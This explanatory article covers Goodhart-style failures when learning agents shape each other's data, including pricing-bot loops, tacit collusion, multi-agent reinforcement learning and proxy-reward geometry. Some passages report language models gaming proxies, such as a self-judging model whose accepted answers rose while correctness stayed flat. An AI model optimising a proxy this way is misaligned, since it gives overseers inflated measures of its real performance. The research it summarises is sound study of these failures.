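# Goodhart-style failures between learning agents: how agents that shape each other's training data drift

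## How one learner's actions become another learner's data

Goodhart-style failures between learning agents can occur when two or more systems learn at the same time and each one's behaviour changes the data the others learn from. Measured scores may keep rising while behaviour moves away from what the designers wanted. The systems may also cycle through the same behaviours, or settle on behaviour that is worse than an alternative they could reach. These systems range from software that sets prices in online shops to language models that write exercises for one another.

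In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them. Its policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that turns observations into actions or outputs. The model has adjustable numbers called parameters, which researchers usually write as θ. Training uses data to change these parameters so that some quantity increases. The makers of a tutoring program may want pupils to understand fractions, but understanding is hard to measure, so they train the program to raise quiz scores. Understanding is the true objective, and the quiz score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

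Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error, and examine what happens to G among the options with the highest M. The result depends on how often large errors occur. With moderate errors, pushing M higher eventually stops improving G, which they call the weak form of the law. If very large errors are common enough, options with those errors dominate the top of the ranking and pushing M higher makes G worse, which is the strong form. For errors of this second kind, they estimate that even a measure with a correlation of 0.99 to the goal can mislead anyone who selects more narrowly than the top 14 per cent.

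That analysis needs only one optimiser. A second learner adds a different difficulty, because the data themselves begin to respond.

### The loop between two agents

Suppose that agents A and B learn side by side. A's actions affect the data that B collects. B updates its policy on those data and then acts differently, which changes the data that A collects. A updates in turn, and the cycle repeats. Coupled learning is learning by two or more agents whose policies change one another's data. For example, several navigation apps forecast travel times, drivers choose their routes based on the forecasts, and the resulting traffic becomes the data for every app's next forecast.

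The navigation example comes from Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, who also supply a convenient notation. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents. Agent 1 draws its data z₁ from a distribution D₁(θ₁, θ₂), and agent 2 draws z₂ from D₂(θ₁, θ₂). In textbook machine learning the distribution would simply be D, and no choice of parameters could alter it. Here both sets of parameters appear in both distributions. One round of learning is then

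θ₁(t+1) = U₁(θ₁(t), z₁(t)), with z₁(t) drawn from D₁(θ₁(t), θ₂(t)),

and the same with the indices exchanged for agent 2. U₁ is whatever training procedure agent 1 uses. In the most practical method that Narang and colleagues study, it is a small step that lowers the agent's loss on the fresh sample.

Typically, θ₂ does not appear in U₁. Agent 2 affects agent 1 only through the sample, so an engineer who inspects agent 1's training code will find no sign of agent 2. The engineer will see non-stationarity, a change over time in the process that generates the data, which agent 1 itself partly causes. Policy drift occurs if agent 1's policy gradually moves away from its starting or intended behaviour over many rounds.

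### Two booksellers

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, written by the biologist Michael Eisen in April 2011, describes the best-known small example. A researcher in Eisen's laboratory tried to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper one at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen followed the listings and worked out the pattern. Once a day the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook moved its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. These two multipliers are enough to reconstruct the prices from the first listing onwards:

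| Round | profnath (0.9983 × rival) | bordeebook (1.270589 × rival) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 at the end of his second day of watching, less than two dollars from the calculated figure.

A change in profnath's price came back multiplied by 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.268. This is the loop gain, the factor by which a small change in one agent's policy returns to it after passing through the others. The change grows if the gain is above 1 in size and dies out if it is below 1. At 1.268, the price rose by almost 27 per cent a round and doubled roughly every three days. An ordinary price of $134.97 would take about 51 rounds to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93, which Eisen saw on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to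 $134.97, because, according to Eisen, somebody had finally noticed.

Neither rule looks dangerous alone. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a per cent is common sense, and Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed the markup to cover buying it elsewhere. The prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook's markup had been under 0.17 per cent, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen.

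Each of these bots applied the same multiplication every day, whatever happened to sales. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) report in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that such rule-based repricing is still far more common in online retail than reinforcement learning or other complex AI. Because the bots that priced the fly book did not learn, the case is evidence about loops but does not directly apply to learners.

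### Replacing the rules with learners

Suppose learner 1 has a single parameter x and learner 2 has a single parameter y. In each round, learner 1 collects a large batch of data whose average is c + ay and sets x to that average, which minimizes the squared error. Learner 2 then collects data whose average is d + bx and sets y to that average. The number a measures how strongly y affects learner 1's data, and b measures how strongly x affects learner 2's data.

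The pair is at rest when x\* = c + ay\* and y\* = d + bx\*. As long as ab is not exactly 1, there is one such point. Now write u and v for the distances of x and y from it. Subtracting the resting values from the update rules gives

new u = a · v, and new v = b · (new u) = ab · v.

After t rounds, the distance is therefore (ab)ᵗ times the original. It shrinks toward zero if |ab| < 1 and grows without limit if |ab| > 1. The loop gain is ab, and the constants c and d don't affect whether the distance shrinks or grows.

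Whether the pair is stable depends only on the product ab. With a = 3 and b = 0.2, the product is 0.6 and the pair is stable, even though learner 1's data shift three times as much as learner 2 does. With a = 1.2 and b = 1.1, the product is 1.32 and the pair is unstable. A designer who knows only one of the two slopes therefore cannot tell whether the pair is stable. Updating simultaneously instead of in turn changes only the pace, because a deviation then takes two rounds to return multiplied by ab.

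The same condition applies to curved responses near a resting point, with a and b as the local slopes. Economists have long used it to study competing firms. *Stability of Cournot duopoly games with isoelastic demands and quadratic costs* (2021), for example, applies it to two producers who each choose a quantity in response to the other's. For larger groups, Narang and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if a single constant combining the sensitivity of every player's data with the shape of every player's loss is below 1. This condition is sufficient, but it is stricter than necessary for the linear pair above.

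Slower learning can stabilize the pair if ab is negative, but not if ab is above 1. Suppose both learners move a fraction η of the way towards their new averages at the same time. If ab is negative, each learner's correction leads to an opposite one, and small steps damp the swings. The pair converges whenever η is less than 2/(1 + |ab|), so with a gain of −1.5 it converges if the learners move less than four fifths of the way. If ab is above 1, the deviations reinforce each other, and a smaller η only slows the movement away from the resting point.

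### Four outcomes

Runaway growth occurs in the linear pair when the gain is above 1, as it did in the fly book's price. In practice, something eventually stops it, such as a price cap or a seller who notices and corrects the price.

The parameters cycle when the gain is exactly −1. Suppose learner 1 copies learner 2 (a = 1) and learner 2 does the opposite of learner 1 (b = −1), with c and d at zero. Starting from y = 1, both parameters alternate between 1 and −1 for ever. An exact −1 would be a coincidence in the linear model, but real markets produce cycles in other ways. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of e-commerce data, describes "resetting" strategies, in which a seller regularly raises its price, hoping that competitors will follow before undercutting resumes. When a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted one, market prices eventually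 rose by 11.4 per cent. However, people had designed these cycles into the rules, and cycling was still fairly rare in the data.

Settling on a poor joint policy is harder to spot because the agents' behavior looks stable. A gain below 1 guarantees that small disturbances die out, but not that the resting point is good. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) studied sellers who repeatedly fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales, leave out the competitor's price, and charge the price that the line predicts will be most profitable.

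One market from their simulations shows the mechanism. Each of two sellers sells 1 − p + ½q units, where p is its own price and q is the rival's, and has no costs. Under competition both charge 2/3, while a monopolist owning both would charge 1. If the sellers knew this formula and responded to each other's latest price, each would change its price by ¼ of the rival's last change, so the loop gain would be 1/16 and prices would reach 2/3 almost at once. Suppose instead that they must learn from their own sales records, and their prices have so far moved in step. A seller who raised its price by 0.10 then lost only 0.05 units in sales, because the rival's simultaneous increase sent some customers back. The line fitted to these records is 1 − ½p, which gives a best price of 1. If the two prices had varied independently around 2/3, the fitted line would have been 4/3 − p and the best price 2/3.

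Baek and colleagues proved that the sellers need no agreement for this to happen. The sellers start from independent random prices, and learning creates the correlation. If their early prices are similar and lie on the same side of the competitive level, prices end up above that level. This outcome is poor for customers, who pay more, while the sellers gain. The outcome can be poor for sellers too. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) let similar sellers keep experimenting with their prices. With a standard, gradually declining amount of experimentation, the same market ended near the competitive price in one run, near the collusive price in another and between the two in a third. Heavier, permanent experimentation brought prices down to the competitive level, but its cost left each seller with less revenue than under ordinary competition. Sellers who included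 the rival's price in their model avoided both problems.

In the remaining outcome, scores rise while true performance falls, and only this outcome is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics by having it judge its own answers without access to the solutions. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. Because true performance did not fall, this is the weak form of the law, but the score had plainly stopped measuring correctness. Separate models for writing and answering questions can fail in the same way. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such a pair agreed more and more often on the same wrong answers while the training reward improved.

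A better proxy fixes only some of these failures, so it matters which kind one is facing. The linear learners have a faultless proxy, since they minimise the error on the latest data and that is exactly what their designers want. They still diverge at a gain of 1.3. One way to tell the kinds apart is to retrain with the true objective in place of the proxy. Zhou did this by rewarding correct answers instead of accepted ones. The gap between the judge's verdict and the truth then hardly changed, and accuracy rose by 0.03, which indicates that the proxy caused the failure. The pair studied by Chen and colleagues is a mixed case, in which a wrong answer serves as the training label and the error then returns through the loop as reward.

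### Distribution shift and data poisoning

Data also change for reasons unrelated to any learner, which is ordinary distribution shift. Demand for umbrellas depends on the weather, so a forecasting model trained on summer data will do badly in November whether or not anyone uses it. In principle, an easy way to distinguish this from change caused by learners is to freeze every policy and see whether the data keep changing.

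Most real data contain some of each. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a model in which a share w of the data comes from a source that the learner cannot influence, while the rest responds to the learner's own predictions. If both learners in the linear pair take a share w of their data from a fixed source of this kind, each slope is multiplied by 1 − w and the loop gain becomes (1 − w)²ab. For learners with the same gain as the two booksellers, a little over 11 per cent of such outside data would be enough to stop the runaway. Outside data can be human text, the result of running a program or a fixed set of documents, provided the learning agents do not influence it.

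Data poisoning also differs from coupled learning in that it needs influence in only one direction. An attacker plants false data, or hides true data, so that a victim learns what the attacker wants. In the linear model, the attacker exploits slope a while slope b is zero, so the loop gain is zero. Coupled learning needs influence in both directions but doesn't require bad intentions. Still, a harmless loop can invite an attack once an outsider understands it. Eisen writes that as soon as he and his acquaintances could predict the booksellers' prices to the fifth significant digit, they started thinking about ways to exploit them.

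## Why learning against another learner breaks the usual guarantees, 1951 to 2017

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in the long run. Mathematicians have proved that some of these methods find the best policy for a single learner. The proofs assume that the agent's world does not change, and a second learner violates that assumption.

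### What a single learner can rely on

The standard model of a single learner's world is the Markov decision process. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines it formally. When the agent takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), and the agent receives a reward that depends on s, a and s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not know the probabilities or the rewards in advance, but both stay fixed while it learns.

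Q-learning, one of the most popular methods, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it makes the update

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)],

where r is the reward just received and α is the learning rate. With finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable pace. The sum of all the learning rates must be infinite, and the sum of their squares must be finite.

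Setting α = 1/t, where t counts the updates, meets both conditions. In a problem with one state and no future to plan for, this makes Q the average of all rewards so far. That average is a good estimate as long as early and late rewards come from the same distribution.

### What the learner faces when its partner learns too

With two agents, the next state depends on both actions, and the world has transition probabilities P(s′|s,a₁,a₂). These are still fixed. However, an agent that sees only its own action does not observe them directly. Suppose that at time t agent 2 chooses action a₂ in state s with probability π₂,ₜ(a₂|s), independently of agent 1's choice. Averaging over agent 2's actions gives the probabilities that agent 1 experiences:

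Pₜ(s′|s,a₁) = Σ over a₂ of π₂,ₜ(a₂|s) · P(s′|s,a₁,a₂).

The left side now has a time index because π₂ does. Agent 1's expected reward is the same kind of weighted average, so it also changes over time.

For example, suppose two robots face a heavy door that opens only if both push. At first robot 2 pushes 10 per cent of the time, so robot 1's pushes work 10 per cent of the time. Later robot 2 learns to push 90 per cent of the time, and robot 1's pushes work nine times as often, although the door has not changed. If robot 1 averages the results of 1,000 pushes from each period, it will estimate a success rate of 50 per cent when the current rate is 90 per cent.

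Subtracting the formula at one time from the formula at the next gives

Pₜ₊₁(s′|s,a₁) − Pₜ(s′|s,a₁) = Σ over a₂ of [π₂,ₜ₊₁(a₂|s) − π₂,ₜ(a₂|s)] · P(s′|s,a₁,a₂).

The amount of probability that shifts in agent 1's environment is zero if agent 2 has stopped changing its policy or if agent 2's action doesn't affect what happens next. Otherwise, it can't exceed the amount that shifts in agent 2's policy, so agent 1's environment changes slowly if agent 2 learns slowly.

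Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat point out in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that agent 2's choices probably depend on the history of play. The current state and action are then no longer enough to predict the next state, as the Markov property requires. According to Zhang and colleagues, this breaks the framework behind most single-agent proofs. Losing a guarantee does not prove that learning will fail, but small games show how it can.

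### Matching pennies

Two players each choose heads or tails. The first, the matcher, wins 1 from the second if the coins match and pays 1 if they differ. If both choose heads half the time, neither can gain by changing policy alone. This makes their pair of policies a Nash equilibrium, the only one in this game.

Let x be the amount by which the matcher's probability of heads exceeds one half, and y the same for the other player. The matcher's expected winnings per round are then 4xy, and the other player's are −4xy. Raising x by a small amount changes the matcher's winnings at the rate 4y, and raising y changes the other player's at the rate −4x. Suppose each player repeatedly changes its own probability by a quarter of its rate. Then

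new x = x + y, and new y = y − x.

The table starts with the matcher at 52 per cent heads and the other player at 50.

| Update | Matcher's chance of heads | Other player's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 2 | 50% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 46% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 6 | 50% | 66% |
| 7 | 66% | 66% |
| 8 | 82% | 50% |

After eight updates the players have gone once around the equilibrium and are 16 times as far from it as when they started. An opponent who always chose tails would have won an average of 0.04 a round from the matcher at the start, and would win 0.64 by the eighth update.

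Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. If each player moves by η times its rate, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + 16η² per update. With η at 0.01, one turn of the spiral takes about 157 updates and leaves the players about 13 per cent further from the equilibrium. Small steps did damp the linear learners with a negative loop gain, because each moved towards a definite target. Here the matcher's rate, 4y, does not depend on x, so nothing in its own payoff moves its probability back towards one half.

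Non-stationarity can ruin learning even when the proxy contains no error, as happens here. The reward is the actual stake of the game, and each player knows its rate of improvement exactly, without sampling noise. If one player froze at, say, 52 per cent heads, the other would move steadily to its best reply and stay there. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent of a player who favours paper learns to play scissors, and the first player then learns to play rock. Coupled prediction can also become chaotic instead of cycling regularly.

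### Fictitious play and Shapley's cycle

A longer memory might help, since the players above respond only to each other's latest policy. Brown's *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949) presented several step-by-step processes that settle at the solution of a game, and in 1951 he published the one now known as fictitious play. In it, each player counts the opponent's past choices, treats their frequencies as the opponent's policy, and picks the best reply. Berger (2007) notes in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players update in turn, whereas almost all later authors have them update simultaneously.

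In matching pennies, memory helps in that the players' frequencies of heads and tails approach one half, although play never settles. Suppose both players respond to each other's past counts, start with heads, update simultaneously, and keep their current coin when the counts are tied. They play heads–heads once, heads–tails twice, tails–tails four times, tails–heads six times, heads–heads eight times, and so on, with each later run two rounds longer than the last. The frequencies approach one half because the runs grow more slowly than the total number of rounds. The matcher has chosen tails in 77 per cent of the first 13 rounds, heads in 68 per cent of the first 31, and tails in 63 per cent of the first 57.

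Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game keep choosing the best response to their opponent's past actions, the frequencies of their actions converge to an equilibrium, though convergence can be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this with games in which each player has n actions and the error, under an unfavorable tie-breaking rule, shrinks only in proportion to t^(−1/n). With ten actions, halving the error at that rate takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

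The frequencies do not converge in every game, though theorists once hoped they would. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) gave a counterexample with three actions per player. Each cell below shows the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

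In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action a third of the time. Suppose instead that they start at row 1, column 1. The row player has no reason to move, but the column player would earn 1 in column 3 and eventually switches to it. The row player then moves to row 3, the column player to column 2, the row player to row 2, and the column player back to column 1. When the row player returns to row 1, the cycle starts again, and the same six combinations repeat in the same order forever.

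This game differs from matching pennies in the length of its runs. Shapley first considered a class of games with the same structure but more varied payoffs. While both players stay at row 1, column 1, row 1 builds up a lead over row 3 in the row player's records. After the column player moves, row 3 needs enough rounds to make up that lead, so the new run must last at least a certain multiple of the old one. Shapley multiplied these minimum ratios for the six runs in a cycle and found a product greater than 1, so the runs grow exponentially. For the payoffs in the table, the product is exactly 1, so a finer analysis was needed. It showed that each run eventually lasts about 1.466 times as long as the one before, or almost ten times as long after a full cycle. The latest runs therefore always make up a large share of the whole history, and the frequencies keep swinging.

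The proof holds however the players break ties, and with small changes it also covers players who take turns updating. Both players here best-respond to accurate records of their true payoffs, so a bad proxy cannot explain the cycle.

Although the players in this cycle never converge, they still do better than at the equilibrium, averaging between about 0.41 and 0.59 each in the long run instead of a third. This is because they never land on a cell that gives both of them zero, so one or the other receives 1 in every round. But the cycling makes prediction and design harder. Neither player's beliefs about the other ever settle, and an engineer who stops the training gets a policy that depends on when it stopped.

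### The climbing game

Cycles need some conflict of interest, but two learners who share a single reward can still settle on a poor outcome. Claus and Boutilier (1998) tested this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with the climbing game, in which both agents receive the same payoff, determined by the pair of actions they choose.

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
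|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint choice is for both agents to play a, which is worth 11. At the start, though, both agents are experimenting, so each faces a partner whose choices are close to random. Matignon and colleagues calculated that agent 1 then earns an average of −6.33 from a, −5.67 from b and 1.67 from c. Action c looks best because it is the only one that never results in the −30. For agent 2, c also has the highest average, at 3.67. Both agents therefore switch to c, and because each now sees the other playing c, neither has much reason to try a again.

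In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, both agents began by choosing *c*, for a reward of 5. One agent then found that choosing *b* while the other stayed at *c* raised the reward to 6. The other agent switched to *b* as well, which raised the reward to 7, but it rose no further. If only one agent then switches to *a*, the reward falls by 37. Agent 1 does better on average with *a* than with *b* only if agent 2 chooses *a* more than 47 per cent of the time and *b* otherwise.

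Claus and Boutilier also proved that learners of this kind reach an equilibrium with near certainty, provided that they try every action infinitely often but experiment less and less. The pair of actions worth 7 is an equilibrium, so the agents can settle on it and earn 4 points a round less than they could. Matignon and colleagues later ran 500 trials with the experimentation schedule tuned for the best results, and plain Q-learners found the pair worth 11 in 16 per cent of them.

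Again the reward is exactly what the designers want. A single learner controlling both actions would avoid the difficulty, because it could try all nine combinations, each with a fixed reward. The failure occurs because each agent judges an action by what its partner happened to be doing during training. Letting the agents see each other's actions isn't enough to solve the problem. In a simpler game with two actions per agent, Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with agents that stored a separate value for each pair of actions, and found only a modest difference. In the climbing game, agents that store these joint values can learn that the pair (a, a) is worth 11, but they still choose their actions according to what they expect their partner to do.

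### Stored experience goes stale

Modern reinforcement learners usually save their experience and train on it many times, which is called experience replay. Each saved item records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For a single learner, an old item is as good as a new one, because the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching the next state has not changed. When a partner is also learning, this probability changes as the partner does, so each item reflects the probabilities when it was saved. Training on old items therefore teaches the agent to act alongside the partner as it was then.

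Papoudakis and colleagues describe a correction that Foerster and others proposed in 2017, based on importance sampling, a way of reweighting old data so that they stand in for new. Suppose the record also includes the partner's action a₂ and how likely it was at the time. Each item then receives the weight

w = π₂,ₜ(a₂|s) / π₂,ₜ₀(a₂|s),

the partner's present probability of that action divided by its earlier one. On average the earlier probability cancels, which leaves the present one.

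In the door example, robot 2 used to push 10 per cent of the time and now pushes 90 per cent of the time. An old success gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and an old failure gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If 10 of 100 old attempts succeeded, the weighted success rate is 90 per cent, which matches how often robot 2 now pushes.

After weighting, ten of the 100 old attempts carry almost all the weight, so by the usual measure of effective sample size the 100 are equivalent to only about 12 fresh ones. Weighting also cannot supply data on an action that the partner now favours but never took before. With many partners, the weights multiply and become more extreme. Even so, Papoudakis and colleagues report that independent Q-learners with this correction performed significantly better on a task in the video game StarCraft.

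### Ignoring, forgetting, modelling and sharing

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts responses to another agent's changing behavior by sophistication. The simplest is to ignore the changes and treat the other agent as part of the environment, as plain Q-learning does.

An agent can also gradually forget old rewards. If Q-learning keeps α at 0.1 instead of letting it shrink, the latest seven rewards carry more than half the weight in the estimate, and the estimate of the robot at the door would soon reflect its partner's improvement. But the single-agent guarantee requires the sum of the squared α values to be finite. A constant α violates that condition, and the estimate never stops fluctuating.

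Some learners in the comparison by Matignon and colleagues ignore low rewards, on the assumption that a partner's mistake caused them. These optimistic learners found the best pair of actions in the climbing game in every trial. When the researchers replaced the certain reward of 7 with an even chance of 14 or 0, the success rate fell to 7 per cent, because the optimistic learners retained the 14 and treated a lucky reward as the result of good actions. Less extreme learners, which give low rewards less weight instead of ignoring them, succeeded in 82 per cent of these trials.

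More sophisticated agents model their opponent. Some assume a particular type of opponent, such as one that always chooses the action worst for them, and prepare for that. Others estimate the opponent's policy from observed behaviour, as fictitious play does in a very simple form. The most sophisticated agents in the survey reason about an opponent who is reasoning about them. Since 2017, some learners have also accounted for how their own actions will change the other's next update.

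Another approach shares information during training. Many systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how good those actions are. Papoudakis and colleagues describe designs from 2017 and 2018 in which the critic sees the observations and actions of all the agents, while each actor sees only its own. The critic can then learn from the fixed probabilities P(s′|s,a₁,a₂) instead of the shifting average over a₂. After training, the designers discard the critic, and each agent acts alone.

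This removes only part of the non-stationarity, because the critic's estimate of future rewards still depends on what all the agents will do later, and their policies keep changing. A better critic also would not have stopped the spiral in matching pennies, where both players already knew the exact effect of every change.

### When independent learners do well

Even so, learners that ignore one another often succeed. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) compared them with multi-agent methods in four simulated environments, with five random starts each. In the video game Pong, a standard independent Q-learner won more than half its games and came a close second to a version that models its opponent, ahead of two well-known methods with shared critics. In a cooperative task where each agent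 knew only the other's destination, independent learners did worse than the multi-agent methods, but adding memory to one of them brought it level.

The formula for Pₜ suggests why a changing opponent does little harm in Pong. Lee and colleagues suspect that a good player mostly needs to put its paddle where the ball is going, whatever the opponent's style. If so, the opponent's policy hardly affects which action is best. Both players also trained a single shared network on their pooled experience, which made the test easier. In a chase with three predators and one prey, the independent agents performed well individually but failed to learn to cooperate with their allies.

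Matignon and colleagues tested a small game in which two agents must agree on an action to earn the top reward. Independent Q-learners found the best solution in all 200 trials when there was no penalty for a mismatch, but in only 6 per cent of trials when the penalty was 100. In a related game with penalties, the success rate ranged from 0 to 96.6 per cent, depending only on how quickly the agents stopped experimenting.

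In some games, learning must settle. Berger considered games with a potential, a single score for the players' joint choice that rises whenever one player's switch raises that player's own payoff. A shared reward is the simplest example. If the players update in turn, as Brown originally proposed, and no two options tie, every switch in fictitious play leads to a higher score. There are only finitely many joint choices, so the switching must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. The argument fails if the players update simultaneously. For example, two people who want to choose the same door but start at different ones may both switch and end up at different doors again.

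The outcome learners settle on can also depend on how much and how long they experiment, as it did for the sellers Wu and Zeevi studied in 2026.

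## From Goodhart's law for one optimiser to failures among several, 1975 to 2019

The players in matching pennies spiral away from equilibrium even though their rewards are exact. Work on Goodhart's law began with a different problem, in which measures stopped working once central banks relied on them.

### Monetary targets and the Lucas critique

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to choose the count that had until then moved most closely with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and the property boom might explain some of the breakdown, but he was struck that it seemed worst for the counts that the banks had chosen as targets.

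At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Charles Goodhart joked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the first reference to the law. Goodhart based the remark on limited observations and never expected people to take it seriously. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular wording in 1997: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

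Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave a theoretical reason for such breakdowns. Economists at the time simulated policies with equations of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y describes the economy, x is the government's policy, ε is a random shock and θ is a list of numbers that they estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they changed x and kept θ. But θ reflects how people decide what to buy, invest and charge, and people decide differently when the policy changes. Lucas concluded that θ depends on the policy.

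One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In a simplified version of his model, output rises above its trend only when inflation exceeds what people expected:

output above trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose k is 0.5 and people expect 2 per cent inflation. In years with 4 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above trend, and an economist who plots the past data will find a dependable line. A government relying on that line might raise inflation permanently to 6 per cent, hoping to keep output 2 per cent above trend. Once people expect 6 per cent, though, the formula gives 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, so output returns to trend while inflation stays at 6 per cent.

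The errors can be large. Lucas compared an investment tax credit that firms expect to last with one they expect to end soon. With his figures, the temporary credit increases the amount of equipment firms want by about seven times as much as the lasting one.

Forecasters re-estimated their equations as the parameters θ drifted. This kept their short-term forecasts good, but Lucas argued that it didn't let them reliably predict the effects of a new policy. He added that some drift has causes other than policy, such as new technology. In his account, the public learns from data that include the government's policy. If the government also refits its equations to the public's latest behaviour and uses them to set policy, each side learns from the other.

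Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's critique but is somewhat more general. Authorities that have announced a target also want to show they met it, so they may change their own behaviour or tolerate manipulation by the firms they regulate.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal G directly and so accepts only options that score above some threshold on a measure M.

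Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact measure. The measure M equals the goal G plus noise, so part of a very high M is probably due to noise. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an option that scores 4 on M has an expected goal value of only 2.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches conditions unlike those in which the relationship between proxy and goal was observed. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, an early draft by Manheim, repeats Garrabrant's example of height and basketball. Taller people tend to be better at it, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. A proxy can fail this way because the fitted relationship was too simple, like a straight line drawn through a short piece of a curve, or because the actual relationship changes beyond some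 boundary.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. Someone who practises basketball to grow taller makes this mistake. The link can also break when people fully understand the relationships. A company that uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills will slow the wind if it builds enough of them, making the map wrong.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator measures its goal G_R with an error X, so its measure is M_R = G_R + X. The agent knows this and looks for options with a high value of M_A = G_A · X, its own goal multiplied by that error. Suppose it finds two options with M_A = 9, one with G_A = 3 and X = 3, the other with G_A = −3 and X = −3. If G_R is 1 for both, M_R is 4 for the first and −2 for the second, so the regulator picks the first, which the agent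 prefers. The agent influenced the result only by choosing which options to put forward. Incentives can also backfire, as in the story (perhaps only a legend) that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred them for the money.

Learners that disturb each other by accident are closer to the windmill company, because each learner's actions change the data it later receives. They do not fit the adversarial variant well, because the second agent in that variant either exploits the measure or responds to a reward for raising it.

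### The geometry of a proxy reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why true performance often rises and then falls as an agent trains on a proxy. For each policy they calculate how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

η(s,a) = Σ over t of γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The policy's expected total reward is η · R, the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. Every policy is a point in space, and together the points fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides. A reward function is a direction across the polytope, and the proxy points in a somewhat different direction from the true reward.

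An agent that always takes the steepest path moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side. It then slides along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy. The straight stretch improves both the proxy and the true reward if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, but the slide may improve only the proxy.

In a two-dimensional example of this, the policies are the points (x, y) with x ≥ −1, y ≥ −1 and x + y ≤ 3. The true reward is x, the proxy is x + 2y, and training starts at (0, 0).

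| Stage | Point | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Agent reaches the side | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Agent reaches the corner | (−1, 4) | 7 | −1 |

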